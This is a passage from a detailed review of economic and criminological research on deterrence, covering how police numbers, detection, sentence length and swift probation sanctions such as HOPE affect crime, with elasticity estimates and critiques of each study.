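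The 75% fall in car theft corresponds to a modest elasticity, because one permanent guard per block is a large increase in policing. In the Once neighbourhood, about 47 officers had previously been on duty at any time across 153 blocks, or 0.31 per block. Raising that to 1 is a 223% increase, which gives an elasticity of −0.33, or −0.17 if only 60% of officers on duty were on patrol. Guarding a block cost about $3,428 a month in wages and prevented the theft of cars worth about $680, so the reduction in car theft alone could not cover the cost.

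Di Tella and Schargrodsky interpret the fall as deterrence. If the guards had worked by putting thieves in prison, thefts would have fallen on every block those thieves used, not only in front of the guarded buildings. They also considered the new parking bans outside some institutions, which covered 11% of the parking space on guarded blocks. The bans could explain a drop of about 0.012 thefts a month, far less than the observed drop of 0.081.

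Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013), in *Do Police Reduce Crime?*, reanalysed the same data and questioned whether the guards reduced crime at all. Thieves may have moved to nearby streets. Guard duty also took more than a third of the officers in Once, although the original researchers report that the police replaced them with staff from other duties. Drivers who could no longer park outside the institutions may have parked around the corner instead. Each of these changes could raise thefts on nearby streets, so using those streets for comparison would exaggerate the benefit of the guards.

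They therefore separated near blocks (up to three blocks from a guarded building) from far ones, and compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with identical records of theft before the attack. Thefts on near blocks rose by 0.061 a month relative to far blocks, while guarded blocks and far blocks did not differ significantly.

This reanalysis has weaknesses too. The matching left only 21 guarded blocks, and 15 of them had no recorded thefts before the attack, so the guards had almost nothing to prevent there. Thieves moving around the corner also cannot easily explain the size of the increase, because the original estimate was that the guards prevented about three thefts a month across all 37 blocks, while thefts on the matched near blocks rose by about 13. Changes in patrols and parking may have contributed, or the increase may partly be chance. Donohue and colleagues say the data do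 not support firm conclusions. But the original result depends heavily on one neighbourhood, Belgrano. Without it, the estimated fall is about 0.05 thefts a month and is not statistically significant.

If thieves moved, it was because guarded streets had become a worse place to steal cars. That would support the idea that offenders respond to sentinels, but the city as a whole would have gained less than the 75% suggests.

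### Extra police in London and Washington

Four bombs exploded on London's transport system on 7 July 2005, and four more attempts failed two weeks later. Police deployment in central London rose by about 35% for six weeks. Draca and colleagues, who had the data on police deployment that the Buenos Aires researchers lacked, compared central with outer boroughs. They measured each borough's change in crime from the same time a year earlier, which removes ordinary seasonal patterns such as tourism.

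Crime fell significantly in central London relative to outer London. In *Panic on the streets of London*, Draca, Machin and Witt (2011) estimate an elasticity of crime with respect to police of −0.3 to −0.4, so the additional officers reduced crime by somewhat more than 10%. They find no strong evidence that offenders moved to other boroughs or waited until the extra police had left.

The bombs also closed some underground stations, led many people to switch to buses or bicycles, and reduced tourism, so thieves may have met fewer victims. Frightened passengers may also have watched strangers more carefully. The researchers tried to rule out these explanations by checking whether crime followed the timing and location of the police deployment more closely than it followed the other changes. Offenders were probably more aware of the police than usual, so hiring the same number of officers without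 publicity might have a smaller effect.

Klick and Tabarrok, whose study Durlauf and Nagin review, examined a similar case in Washington DC that did not involve bombings. They used the national terror alert, which the government raised and lowered four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Their estimate of the elasticity was also −0.3, but it relies on anecdotal reports that police presence rose by half during alerts. Durlauf and Nagin add that a short alert cannot show what a permanent increase in police would do, because criminals may wait for the alert to end.

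Most of the extra officers in both cities were there to be seen, so these studies mainly measure the sentinel role. But officers on the street also make arrests, and both elasticities include any effect of those arrests.

### Fewer troopers in Oregon

Oregon laid off 35% of its roadway troopers in February 2003, solely because of budget cuts. DeAngelo and Hansen (2014) found in *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* that the layoffs sharply reduced traffic citations and that road deaths and injuries then rose significantly. The estimates were similar whether they chose comparison areas by geography or by a statistical method.

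Road deaths are a useful measure because they don't depend on the police noticing an offence. With a third of the troopers gone, the state would have recorded less speeding even if drivers had gone faster. But deaths measure dangerous driving only indirectly. For instance, some injured people may have died because help took longer to arrive.

Incapacitation is much less of a problem here than in studies of burglary or robbery, since a driver with a speeding ticket is usually back on the road within minutes. The rise in deaths is therefore good evidence that drivers respond to enforcement. Drivers slow down when they see a patrol car, and may also slow down on an empty road because they remember their last ticket. The layoffs weakened both effects, so the rise in deaths doesn't show which one matters more.

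### The size of police forces

Other researchers have studied how many officers cities employ. This is closer to the choice governments usually face, but changes in hiring that have nothing to do with crime are harder to find.

Steven Levitt used the timing of elections to estimate the effect of police on crime, because mayors and governors have an incentive to hire officers before a vote. Justin McCrary found a computational error in this work, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after he corrected it. Levitt replied with a new method based on the number of firefighters and civil service workers and got similar estimates. Evans and Owens used federal grants for hiring officers. Shi studied Cincinnati after a riot over a white police officer's fatal shooting of an unarmed Black man. Officers there made fewer arrests for minor crimes, partly from fear of being accused of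 racial profiling, and crime rose.

In 2018 Aaron Chalfin and McCrary published estimates for American cities from 1960 to 2010. They showed that official counts of police officers contain many errors. Random errors make the effect of police look smaller than it is, because some of the apparent changes in police numbers never happened. They corrected for this by using two separate counts of the same police forces.

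| Study | Source of the change | Elasticity, violent crime | Elasticity, property crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | Hiring before elections | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Evans and Owens | Federal hiring grants | −0.99 | −0.26 |
| Shi | Fewer arrests after a riot | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Chalfin and McCrary | Changes in force size, corrected for errors | −0.34 | −0.17 |

The estimates for property crime are fairly close, while those for violent crime differ by a factor of three. Durlauf and Nagin, writing before Chalfin and McCrary's paper, summarised the research as showing that 10% more police presence reduces total crime by about 3%. They are more confident in studies of single events, such as the one in Cincinnati, than in comparisons across many cities, because cities differ in ways that the data may not measure.

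All of these figures combine the two roles of police, as well as deterrence and incapacitation. In a 2022 study, Chalfin, Benjamin Hansen, Emily Weisburst and Morgan Williams estimated that American cities prevent about one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers they add. They also found that larger forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes, which is hard to explain if police reduce crime mainly by locking up offenders. This fits the sentinel role better, because crimes that police deter don't lead to arrests.

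The effect of extra officers also depends on what they do. Nagin and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s that found no evidence that faster responses to emergency calls lead to more arrests, probably because most people call after the offender has left. Randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign where officers patrol, are a better way to compare police tactics.

### DNA databases

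A DNA database can raise the chance of being caught without adding officers on patrol. Police take a sample from someone after an arrest or conviction and can then match it to traces from later crime scenes. The database doesn't stop a crime in progress, so the offender still gets the gain from the crime. DNA databases therefore come closest to isolating the effect of the chance of being caught.

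Jennifer Doleac studied American state DNA databases in a 2017 paper. States extended their databases to new groups of offenders on particular dates, so she could compare people who had to give a sample with similar people who had narrowly avoided it. Violent offenders in the database were 17% less likely to be convicted again within five years, and property offenders were 6% less likely. These figures probably understate how much the databases deterred crime, because people in a database are more likely to be convicted if they do reoffend.

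Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Doleac and Rasmus Landersø tried to separate the effects of DNA registration on deterrence and detection in a 2021 study of Denmark, which greatly expanded its DNA database in 2005. Registration reduced reoffending within a year by up to 42%. They estimated that a 1% rise in the probability of detection reduces crime by more than 2%, an elasticity several times larger than those for police numbers.

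There are good reasons for such a large difference. Adding 10% more officers may raise an individual burglar's risk of arrest by much less than 10%, whereas a person who has given a DNA sample knows the police can now identify him. The people in the Danish study were also already known to the police, so many may have been close to the point where offending stops being worthwhile, and the general public might respond much less.

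The Danish estimate also depends on assumptions. The researchers could observe a new crime only when the police connected it to someone, so they had to infer how many crimes went undetected. A DNA match can help convict a suspect as well as find him, so the database may also raise the chance of conviction after arrest, the part of certainty that other studies provide little evidence about.

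## Natural experiments that changed sentences and fines

A longer prison sentence can reduce crime through deterrence and through incapacitation, so a fall in crime after a state lengthens its sentences doesn't show that the change deterred anyone. Researchers have two main ways to isolate deterrence. One is to compare people who are free at the same time but would receive different penalties for their next offence. The other is to look only at the first few years after a law adds time to sentences, when the people it covers would have been in prison under the old law anyway.

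### California's three-strikes law

California adopted its three-strikes law in 1994. A conviction for a serious or violent felony counts as a strike. One strike doubles the sentence for any later felony. Two strikes raise it to at least 25 years to life, and until 2012 this applied even if the third felony was minor.

In *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, Helland and Tabarrok (2007) compared two groups of former prisoners who had each faced two charges that could count as strikes. Courts had convicted one group on both charges, and the other group of one strike and a lesser offence. They argue that this difference is largely luck, depending for example on the quality of an eyewitness or the prosecutor's eagerness to make a deal. Both groups had left prison, so incapacitation can't explain a difference in their later arrests.

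Police arrested the two-strike group about 20% less often, according to Nagin. In *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (2017), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman reran the analysis for California alone and got 15%. Helland and Tabarrok also ran the comparison in other states. They found no difference between the groups in Illinois and New York, which had no such law, but did find one in Texas, which had a similar law.

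The deterrent effect is small relative to the change in the penalty. Helland and Tabarrok put the average third-strike term at 22 years and the term without the law at no more than 64 months. Roodman calculates an elasticity of −0.12 from these figures.

Roodman also found two problems when he reanalysed the data. The two-strike group averaged 7.6 earlier arrests and the comparison group 8.5, so the two-strike group may have been less inclined to offend anyway. The effect also came almost entirely from drug offences, for which police arrested the two-strike group 31% less often. For the major violent and property crimes the difference was 0.3%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a moderate effect on serious crime is still possible. But if the law mainly deterred drug dealing, other dealers probably took over the trade.

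Selection could also hide some of the deterrent effect. Prosecutors may insist on a second strike for defendants they consider dangerous, and the two-strike group would then have offended more than the comparison group without the law.

Radha Iyengar studied the same law in 2008 by comparing people who had committed the same crimes in a different order, and her results imply an elasticity of about −0.10. Roodman thinks she misread the statute by assuming that any felony counts as a strike once a person has a first strike. The law counts only serious or violent felonies, so some of the people she compared faced the same penalties.

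### Turning 18

In Florida, as in most American states, juvenile courts deal with people who offend before their 18th birthday, and harsher adult courts deal with those who offend later. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, reasoned that jobs, maturity and opportunities for crime change gradually around that age, while the penalty rises overnight. If young people fear adult punishment, offending should drop suddenly at 18.

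The study followed 64,073 people whom Florida police had arrested for a felony before the age of 17, using exact dates of birth and offence. For each week after their 17th birthday, it calculated the chance that those not yet arrested again would be arrested for a serious crime. At 18 the odds of arrest fell by 1.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data rule out a fall of 11% or more.

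Lee and McCrary estimate that the average time in custody after an arrest rose by about 230%, from 63 days to 207. Dividing 11% by 230% gives an elasticity no stronger than −0.048. They also built a version of Becker's model in which people choose each day whether to offend, and concluded that an elasticity stronger than −0.13 would be inconsistent with their data.

This design separates deterrence from incapacitation because nobody has yet served an adult sentence when they turn 18. Lee and McCrary measured incapacitation separately. Within 30 days of an arrest, police rearrested about 20% of people arrested just before turning 18, compared with about 10% of those arrested just after, probably because adults stay in custody longer. Someone comparing all 17-year-olds with all 18-year-olds could mistake this drop for deterrence.

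Lee and McCrary make this point about an influential 1998 study by Steven Levitt. He used annual figures for American states to compare juvenile with adult crime and punishment, and his results imply an elasticity of −0.40 for violent crime. His data also included young people with no record, who may respond differently from those with one.

A weakness of the Florida study is that it counts arrests instead of crimes. If police let minors off with a warning, arrests would jump at 18, which could hide a real fall in offending. Lee and McCrary therefore left out less serious crimes and chose people who already had a record, since police have less reason to spare them one. They found no significant drop in arrests at 18 for either violent or property crime.

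Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young people instead of police records. Nagin reports that in her study, young men's estimate of the chance of being jailed for stealing a car rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which their state treats them as adults. Hjalmarsson found no convincing evidence that they reported committing less crime.

Turning 18 in Florida changed the likelihood of adult punishment as well as the length of sentences. The chance that an arrest led to adult prosecution rose from about 20% to between 60% and 70%, and the chance of an adult prison or jail sentence rose from about 3% to 17%. The study therefore also tests the later steps that determine p, from charge to penalty, and finds little response in offending to any of them.

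### The Italian pardon

On 1 August 2006 Italy released almost 22,000 prisoners, more than a third of the total, because its prisons were overcrowded. The pardon cancelled up to three years of a person's remaining sentence, but anyone who committed a new crime within five years and received more than two years for it would also have to serve the cancelled time.

Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, compared released prisoners who faced different sentences for the same new crime only because they had entered prison at different times. For example, two robbers with the same original sentence might enter prison a year apart and be released on the same day, the first with one year cancelled and the second with two. If either commits another crime, the cancelled time is added to the new sentence, so for a crime that carries ten years the first faces eleven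 and the second twelve. Both robbers are free, so incapacitation doesn't affect the comparison.

Their sample contained 20,950 people, of whom 11.5% were back in prison within seven months. Each additional cancelled month reduced that chance by 0.16 percentage points. The elasticity of −0.74 follows in three steps:

1. The average original sentence was 39 months and the average cancelled time was 14.5, so a typical person expected 53.5 months for a new offence. One extra month is 1.87% of that.
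2. A fall of 0.16 points from 11.5% is a fall of 1.39%.
3. Dividing 1.39 by 1.87 gives 0.74.

The expected rate of return to prison over a full year was 18% to 20%. The same 0.16-point reduction is a smaller share of that rate, so the elasticity shrinks to between −0.43 and −0.47. This assumes that the threat prevented no further returns to prison after the seventh month.

These are some of the largest estimates for the severity of punishment, but each cancelled month both added a month to the threat and took a month off the time served. If prison makes people more likely to offend, those with more cancelled time may have reoffended less because they had spent less time inside. Drago and colleagues assume that time served has no effect, citing research that it does not increase reoffending. Roodman found serious problems in the main study they rely on and notes that most good studies find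 that it does. He still thinks that deterrence probably explains much of the result, and points out that telling someone the exact sentence he faces if he reoffends may frighten him more than a change in the criminal code.

The threat had no apparent effect on people whose original sentences were relatively long, perhaps because an extra year matters less to someone who already expects to serve many.

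In *The Incapacitation Effect of Incarceration*, Barbarino and Mastrobuoni used eight earlier Italian pardons to measure how much prison reduces crime by keeping offenders locked up. They estimate that the elasticity of crime with respect to incapacitation is between −0.17 and −0.30, so imprisonment reduces crime even if the threat of it deters no one.

### Laws that add time to sentences

Daniel Kessler and Steven Levitt studied Proposition 8, a 1982 California law that added five years to the sentences of some repeat offenders. These offenders would have gone to prison anyway, so the extra time would only begin to keep them off the streets after their original sentences ended. Any fall in crime before then should be due to deterrence. Kessler and Levitt reported in 1999 that some of the crimes covered by the law fell by 4%.

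Cheryl Webster, Anthony Doob and Franklin Zimring objected in 2006 that this result depended on using data only from every other year. When they added the missing years, they found that crime had started falling before the law passed. Levitt disputed their criticism. If the decline had already begun, the comparison cannot show how much of the 4% was due to the longer sentences.

David Abrams applied the same reasoning to American state laws that lengthen sentences for crimes committed with a gun. He looked at the first three years because people convicted of typical crimes would have served about three years anyway. Gun robberies fell 6.6% in the first year and were down 17.9% by the third, which he converts to an elasticity of about −0.1. Gun assaults hardly changed. Roodman notes that Abrams tested both these laws and mandatory minimum sentences on two kinds of crime, and found a clear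 effect in only one of the four combinations.

Steven Raphael and Jens Ludwig found no apparent effect from Project Exile, which sent felons caught with guns in Richmond, Virginia, to federal courts with much harsher sentences. They compared homicide arrests of adults with those of juveniles, and gun homicides in Richmond with those in cities where homicide had followed a similar trend.

### Drink-driving

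Drink-driving penalties include fines, licence suspensions and jail, and they rise sharply at fixed blood alcohol levels. Benjamin Hansen used Washington State's thresholds of 0.08% and 0.15% in a 2015 study. A driver who measures 0.081% has drunk almost exactly as much as one who measures 0.079%, but is much more likely to be punished.

Being just over the lower blood-alcohol limit reduced a driver's chance of reoffending by up to 2 percentage points, or 17%. Being just over the higher limit, which brings heavier penalties, reduced it by another percentage point, or 9%. Jail terms at these limits are too short to explain much of the reduction, although losing a licence may keep some drivers off the road for a while.

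Hansen's result mostly reflects specific deterrence, the effect of having been punished. But a conviction also raises the penalty for the next offence, so these drivers had more to fear from reoffending.

Earlier increases in drink-driving penalties had less effect. Roodman summarises a 1982 book by H. Laurence Ross, who found that accidents and deaths did not clearly fall after Finland raised its maximum prison term from two years to four in 1950, or after it raised the maximum for fatal accidents to eight years in 1957. Ross suggested that longer sentences matter little when drivers are unlikely to be caught, and that police and courts may avoid imposing penalties they consider excessive.

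Only his second explanation, which resembles Andreoni's argument about juries, could account for a gap between the effects of certainty and severity. In Becker's model, a low chance of punishment weakens the response to a 1% rise in either certainty or severity, and for a risk-neutral person it weakens both responses equally.

### Comparing the estimates

The table lists the severity estimates alongside those for detection and policing. Each row measures a response to something different, and the comparison has to allow for that.

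| Study or source | What changed | Offences | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draca and colleagues | Police in central London | All crime | −0.3 to −0.4 |
| Di Tella and Schargrodsky | Police guards in Buenos Aires | Car theft | −0.33 |
| Anker and colleagues | Probability of detection, from Danish DNA records | Reoffending | stronger than −2 |
| Helland and Tabarrok | Sentence for a third strike | Felony arrests | −0.06 to −0.12 |
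| Lee and McCrary | Time in custody after turning 18 | Serious felonies | 0 to −0.05 |
| Abrams | Extra time for using a gun | Gun robbery | about −0.1 |
| Drago and colleagues | Threat of serving cancelled time | Return to prison | −0.43 to −0.74 |
| Older comparisons between places, from Entorf | Probability of punishment | Various | −0.7 (median) |
| Older comparisons between places, from Entorf | Severity of punishment | Various | −0.4 (median) |

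Most of the severity estimates are smaller than the estimates for police, but the Italian ones are larger. In the older comparisons, certainty also has a larger effect than severity, but errors in counting crime exaggerate the certainty estimates.

A fair comparison of two elasticities would use the same offence, the same starting level and the same percentage change. No pair in the table meets all three conditions. The offence matters because responses can differ even within one study. In Abrams's study, gun robbery fell but gun assault barely changed. The people affected also matter. Drago and colleagues studied former prisoners who each faced a personal threat, while the extra officers in London could deter anyone who saw them.

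A 1% rise in police numbers is also different from a 1% rise in the chance of being caught. Suppose that 10% more officers raise the chance of arrest by 5%, and crime falls by 3%. The elasticity of crime is then −0.3 with respect to police and −0.6 with respect to the chance of arrest. But some of the 3% fall may come from fewer opportunities to steal rather than from the risk of arrest.

Lengthening a prison sentence may deter less crime when the sentence is already long. Suppose a town would have 100 burglaries a year with no prison sentences, 80 with a six-month sentence, 72 with one year and 70 with five years. Raising the sentence from six months to one year reduces burglaries by 10%, but raising it from one year to five reduces them by less than 3%. A researcher who observed only the second change might conclude that prison doesn't deter burglary, although the five-year sentence prevents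 30% of burglaries compared with no prison sentence.

When the change in sentences is large, the elasticity depends on how it is calculated. Lee and McCrary get only −0.06 from the same three-strikes study because they divide a 20% fall in crime by an increase in sentences of more than 300%. Roodman starts from a 15% fall and uses logarithms, which count a quadrupling as two doublings. Using logarithms would change Lee and McCrary's limit for Florida from −0.05 to about −0.09.

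Elasticities also leave out costs. Roodman estimates that California was spending about $300 million a year on extra prison time for third-strike offenders. The same money would have paid for 1.9% more policing. At an elasticity of −0.35, that would have prevented about 19,000 crimes a year, or one for every $16,000. For this reason, Durlauf and Nagin recommend moving money from long sentences to police, although they call their conclusions tentative.

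### What the reviews conclude

In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed about twenty years of economic research. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. The first finding concerns police, not the certainty of punishment as such, and having less evidence on severity does not show that severity has no effect.

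The NIJ's widely quoted summary is based on Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*. Nagin restates its main conclusion, that the certainty of apprehension deters better than the severity of the consequences, as a correction to Beccaria. Consequences still matter in his account, because being caught deters only if something unpleasant results. For some people, the disapproval of family and friends after an arrest may be enough.

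His claim about severity mostly concerns making long sentences longer. He thinks crime falls quickly as sentences rise from zero and then levels off, as in the burglary example. The NIJ explains in an addendum to its summary that short and moderate sentences may deter, while extending already lengthy ones has at best a very modest effect. It also says there is no evidence that raising the likelihood of conviction or imprisonment increases deterrence. Its headline claim that certainty is "vastly" more powerful than punishment omits these limits.

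The Florida study fits Nagin's account less well than he suggests. He counts it as evidence that adding to long sentences achieves little, but the average time in custody rose only from about two months to seven when offenders turned 18. If adding to short sentences deters people much more than adding to long ones, there should have been a visible drop in offending at that age. However, the average combines people who served no time with people who served years, and young offenders may care unusually little about the future.

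The evidence on the death penalty is even weaker. The NIJ quotes a finding by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, that the research does not show whether capital punishment increases homicide, reduces it or has no effect. One reason is that the studies did not account for the prison sentences murderers would otherwise receive, so they could not isolate the additional effect of the threat of execution.

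## Field trials of patrols and of swift, certain, modest penalties

In a field trial, the police or the courts decide in advance which streets or offenders get more enforcement. If they choose by lottery, the groups differ only by chance at the start, and researchers don't have to argue, as they do when a bombing or a budget cut changes enforcement, that nothing else changed. Trials have tested police patrols and programmes that punish people on probation quickly and lightly for almost every violation.

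### Routine patrol in Kansas City

From October 1972 to September 1973, the police in Kansas City, Missouri, varied the number of patrol cars across 15 beats with about 148,000 residents. Kelling, Pate and colleagues (*The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment*, 1974) grouped the beats in threes, matching them on crime, calls for service, income and ethnic composition. In each group, one beat kept its usual single car and another got two to three times as much patrol. In the third, officers stopped patrolling and entered only to answer calls.

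Surveys of residents and businesses found no significant differences in burglary, car theft, robbery or vandalism, the crimes that patrols should be best at preventing. Residents' fear of crime didn't change either. Recorded crime differed on one measure, and the researchers attributed that difference to chance.

With only five beats in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Offenders may also have noticed little change. An average beat covered about two square miles, so even three cars were easy to miss, and the cars withdrawn from the unpatrolled beats still drove around their edges. Officers were free between calls about 60% of the time, and spent as much of that time on non-police matters as on mobile patrol. Kelling and colleagues warned against concluding that police presence never reduces crime or that cities need fewer officers. Their result applies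 to officers patrolling a large area by car with no particular target.

### Concentrated patrols and displaced crime

Crime is concentrated on a small number of streets, and later trials sent officers there. In Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd studied 110 such "hot spots" and had the police roughly double patrols at half of them. They reported in 1995 that those places had 6% to 13% fewer calls about crime than the others.

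In a 2019 review, Anthony Braga and colleagues pooled 65 evaluations of hot-spot policing, not all of them randomised. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests in these evaluations. Braga and Weisburd later estimated an average reduction of about 16% relative to comparison sites. Crime usually fell slightly in the surrounding streets too, perhaps because offenders didn't know exactly where the extra patrols ended.

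The largest trial had less encouraging results. In 2016 the city of Bogotá, working with Blattman, Green and colleagues, randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both, or neither (*Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, 2021). The direct effects on crime were modest, even on the worst streets, and in most cases crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. In the 2019 version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2% to 3% from the two policies together.

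Displacement can bias a trial that compares neighbouring streets. Suppose two streets each have ten crimes a month, and extra patrols on one push two crimes onto the other. The patrolled street now has eight and its neighbour twelve, so patrols appear to cut crime by a third, although the total is still twenty. The Bogotá trial was large enough to measure spillovers, but few streets in a crowded city are completely unaffected by patrols nearby, which makes the estimates less precise.

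Property crime seemed to move elsewhere most easily. Homicides and rapes fell by about 5% across the city, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. They think crimes with a sustained motive move more readily than crimes of passion. A thief can look for another target, whereas a fight that a patrol prevents may never happen elsewhere.

Some thieves in Buenos Aires may have moved to other streets, which would still be a response to the police. But patrols, like the guards there, also remove opportunities for crime, so none of these trials measures the effect of certainty alone.

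### HOPE probation in Hawaii

Probation is a sentence served in the community under supervision. A court can revoke it and send the offender to prison for breaking the rules. In Honolulu in 2004, Judge Steven Alm noticed that people had often broken the rules about ten times before probation officers asked him to revoke their probation. The officers had mostly given warnings for the earlier violations because a request to revoke took about four hours to prepare.

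Alm started a programme called Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE) with about three dozen people. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, describe how it works:

1. A judge warns probationers in open court that every violation will have consequences.
2. Probationers call a hotline each morning to learn whether they have to take a drug test that day. At first this happens about six times a month.
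3. Officers arrest anyone who fails a test and report the violation on a two-page form.
4. A judge holds a hearing, usually within 72 hours, and typically imposes a few days in jail. The person then goes back on probation.
5. People who keep failing tests have to enter drug treatment.

Ordinary probationers were tested for drugs about once a month, on a date they knew beforehand. If a drug is detectable for three days, someone who stops taking it three days before the test runs no risk of a positive result. If the office instead picks six test days out of 30 at random, one use has about a 50% chance of leading to a positive test, so even HOPE doesn't make detection of a single use certain. Three uses spread over the month have about a 90% chance of leading to at least one positive test.

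In October 2007 the evaluators began a randomised trial with 493 probationers whom officers considered most likely to fail. They assigned 330 to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation, and kept everyone in their assigned group for the analysis, including the 7% of the HOPE group who never came to a warning hearing. The first five rows of the table cover one year. The last two come from *HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016), which followed the same people for 76 months.

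| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments missed | 9% | 23% |
| Drug tests positive | 13% | 46% |
| People rearrested | 21% | 47% |
| People whose probation was revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Average days of incarceration imposed | 138 | 267 |
| New charges per person, 76 months | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Returned to prison, 76 months | 13% | 27% |

The drug-test result probably understates the difference in drug use, since ordinary probationers could prepare for their tests. The figures on revocation and prison are harder to interpret because they depend on officials' decisions as well as offenders' behavior. After a violation, HOPE officers ask a judge to modify probation, whereas other officers eventually ask to revoke it. HOPE judges also later began releasing compliant people from probation up to three years early, after which they could no longer go to prison for violating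 it.

Arrests are therefore a better measure of crime. The one-year reduction in arrests of 26 percentage points is very large, but the long-term effect is smaller. Over 76 months the HOPE group had 19% fewer new charges, with a p-value of 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Most of the difference came from drug charges, with little difference in property crime.

### The replication in four places

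The US Department of Justice funded a larger trial to see whether HOPE would work elsewhere. In 2012, courts in Clackamas County, Oregon; Essex County, Massachusetts; Saline County, Arkansas; and Tarrant County, Texas, began randomly assigning probationers to HOPE or ordinary probation. The trial enrolled 1,504 people, three times as many as the Hawaii trial. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) published the main results in *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment*.

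HOPE did not reduce arrests, revocations or new convictions overall. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, concluded that it worked as well as ordinary probation but no better, and that its median costs over six months were significantly higher. CrimeSolutions, a US government register of evaluated crime programmes, reports that new convictions averaged 0.50 in the HOPE group and 0.3 in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. Revocations were higher under HOPE at two of the sites, according to the 2016 paper's conclusion, which the local news site Hawaii Free Press reprinted.

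More frequent testing can raise revocations because it uncovers violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. Unless people respond by breaking the rules less often, officials have more reasons to send them to prison.

### Why HOPE may have failed to replicate

HOPE may have worked better in Hawaii because ordinary probation there was weaker. Ordinary probationers in Honolulu could break the rules many times with little consequence, so HOPE greatly increased the chance of punishment. The same programme would change much less in a county where officers already test often and respond to violations. But results were consistent across the four replication sites even though their ordinary probation differed, so this explanation would have to apply to all four.

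HOPE is also hard to deliver because police, jails, judges, lawyers and probation officers all have to act within days. Hawken and Kleiman warned in 2009 that other places might not manage it. Honolulu had expanded the programme slowly, and its probation officers all had master's degrees in social work and training in behavioural therapy. However, the replication's evaluators rated delivery as good to excellent. Zajac, Dawes and Arsenault (2020), in *The implementation of the honest opportunity probation with enforcement demonstration field experiment*, describe the results as null or even harmful, even though the programme was delivered much as designed.

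The Hawaii program was not delivered perfectly either. Hawken and colleagues found that probation officers used discretion over missed appointments, and that violators were much more likely to be punished than under ordinary probation but far from certain to be. In a survey of only 38 probationers, respondents overestimated this risk. Alm's reputation may have helped deter them. If so, a new court could follow the same procedures and still deter people less, at least at first.

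The replication also included a broader range of moderate- and high-risk offenders than the Hawaiian programme, where officers picked people who were doing badly on probation. About two-thirds of the Hawaiian participants used methamphetamine, and those in the randomised trial there averaged about 17 earlier arrests. A programme that mainly stops drug use will reduce other crimes only among people who commit them because of drugs, and the long-term results suggest that even in Hawaii the effect was mostly on drug offences.

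Hawaii's results may also have been unusually good by chance, or have depended on enthusiasm that is hard to copy. Kleiman had helped propose a programme of this kind in 1997, before he evaluated Hawaii's, whereas a separate team evaluated the replication. Several judges in the Hawaiian trial got similar results, so the effect didn't depend on Alm alone. But a randomised trial of a similar programme in Delaware also found no benefit, and the four-site trial is a better guide than Hawaii's to what other places should expect.

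### Certainty with low severity

The two trials compare a high chance of a few days in jail with a low chance of a long prison term. These threats can have the same expected sanction. For example, a 60% chance of five days and a 2% chance of 150 days both have an expected sanction of three days, so a risk-neutral person responds to them equally. A finding that HOPE does no better than ordinary probation may therefore show that courts can replace a rare heavy penalty with a frequent light one without losing deterrence, and it does not show that certainty is useless. The evaluators didn't establish whether the expected sanctions were equal, though.

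The results are harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that certain, swift and mild punishment is clearly better. If it were, offending should have fallen at sites where officials delivered it well.

In HOPE, one judge initially gave an average of six weeks in jail for a first violation, while the others gave about one week, but his probationers did not violate less often. The judges then moved towards shorter and more uniform sentences. This supports the idea that once punishment is likely, adding weeks achieves little, but the evidence rests largely on a single judge.

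Neither trial can isolate the effect of certainty, because HOPE changed several things at once. Probationers faced more tests, on unpredictable days, and a judge warned them personally. Officials punished a larger share of the violations they detected, punished them sooner, and sent people who kept failing tests to treatment. The evaluators in Hawaii acknowledged that they could not tell whether random testing would have worked without the jail sanctions. Trials in which tax authorities vary only the threat of an audit come closer to isolating the effect of the chance of being caught.

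The effect of the speed of punishment is even harder to isolate. Someone who fails a HOPE test is taken into custody immediately, while a violation that waits months for a hearing may never be punished. To measure the effect of speed, a court would have to keep testing, conviction and sentences the same and delay the penalty for a random half of violators. Neither HOPE trial did this, so they provide no direct evidence that speed matters.

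### Twice-daily alcohol tests in South Dakota

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme applies the same principle to alcohol. It began in 2005, mainly for people arrested for repeat drink-driving. Participants must not drink, and most take a breath test every morning and evening. Others wear a bracelet that detects alcohol through the skin. Anyone who fails goes to jail immediately, usually for a day or two. More than 17,000 people had taken part by 2010.

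The programme was not randomised. Beau Kilmer and colleagues used differences in when counties adopted it to estimate, in 2013, that it reduced repeat drink-driving arrests by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%. These figures cover everyone in a county, including people who never took part, so the effect on participants must have been larger if the programme caused the reductions. The evidence on traffic crashes was mixed. In a 2020 study of individuals, Kilmer and Greg Midgette estimated that participation roughly halved the chance of rearrest or revocation within a year.

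Counties that joined early may have differed from the others in ways that also affected crime, such as having more determined sheriffs. The counties were not chosen by lottery, which would have ruled this out, so the design is weaker than that of the HOPE replication, even though the results are better.

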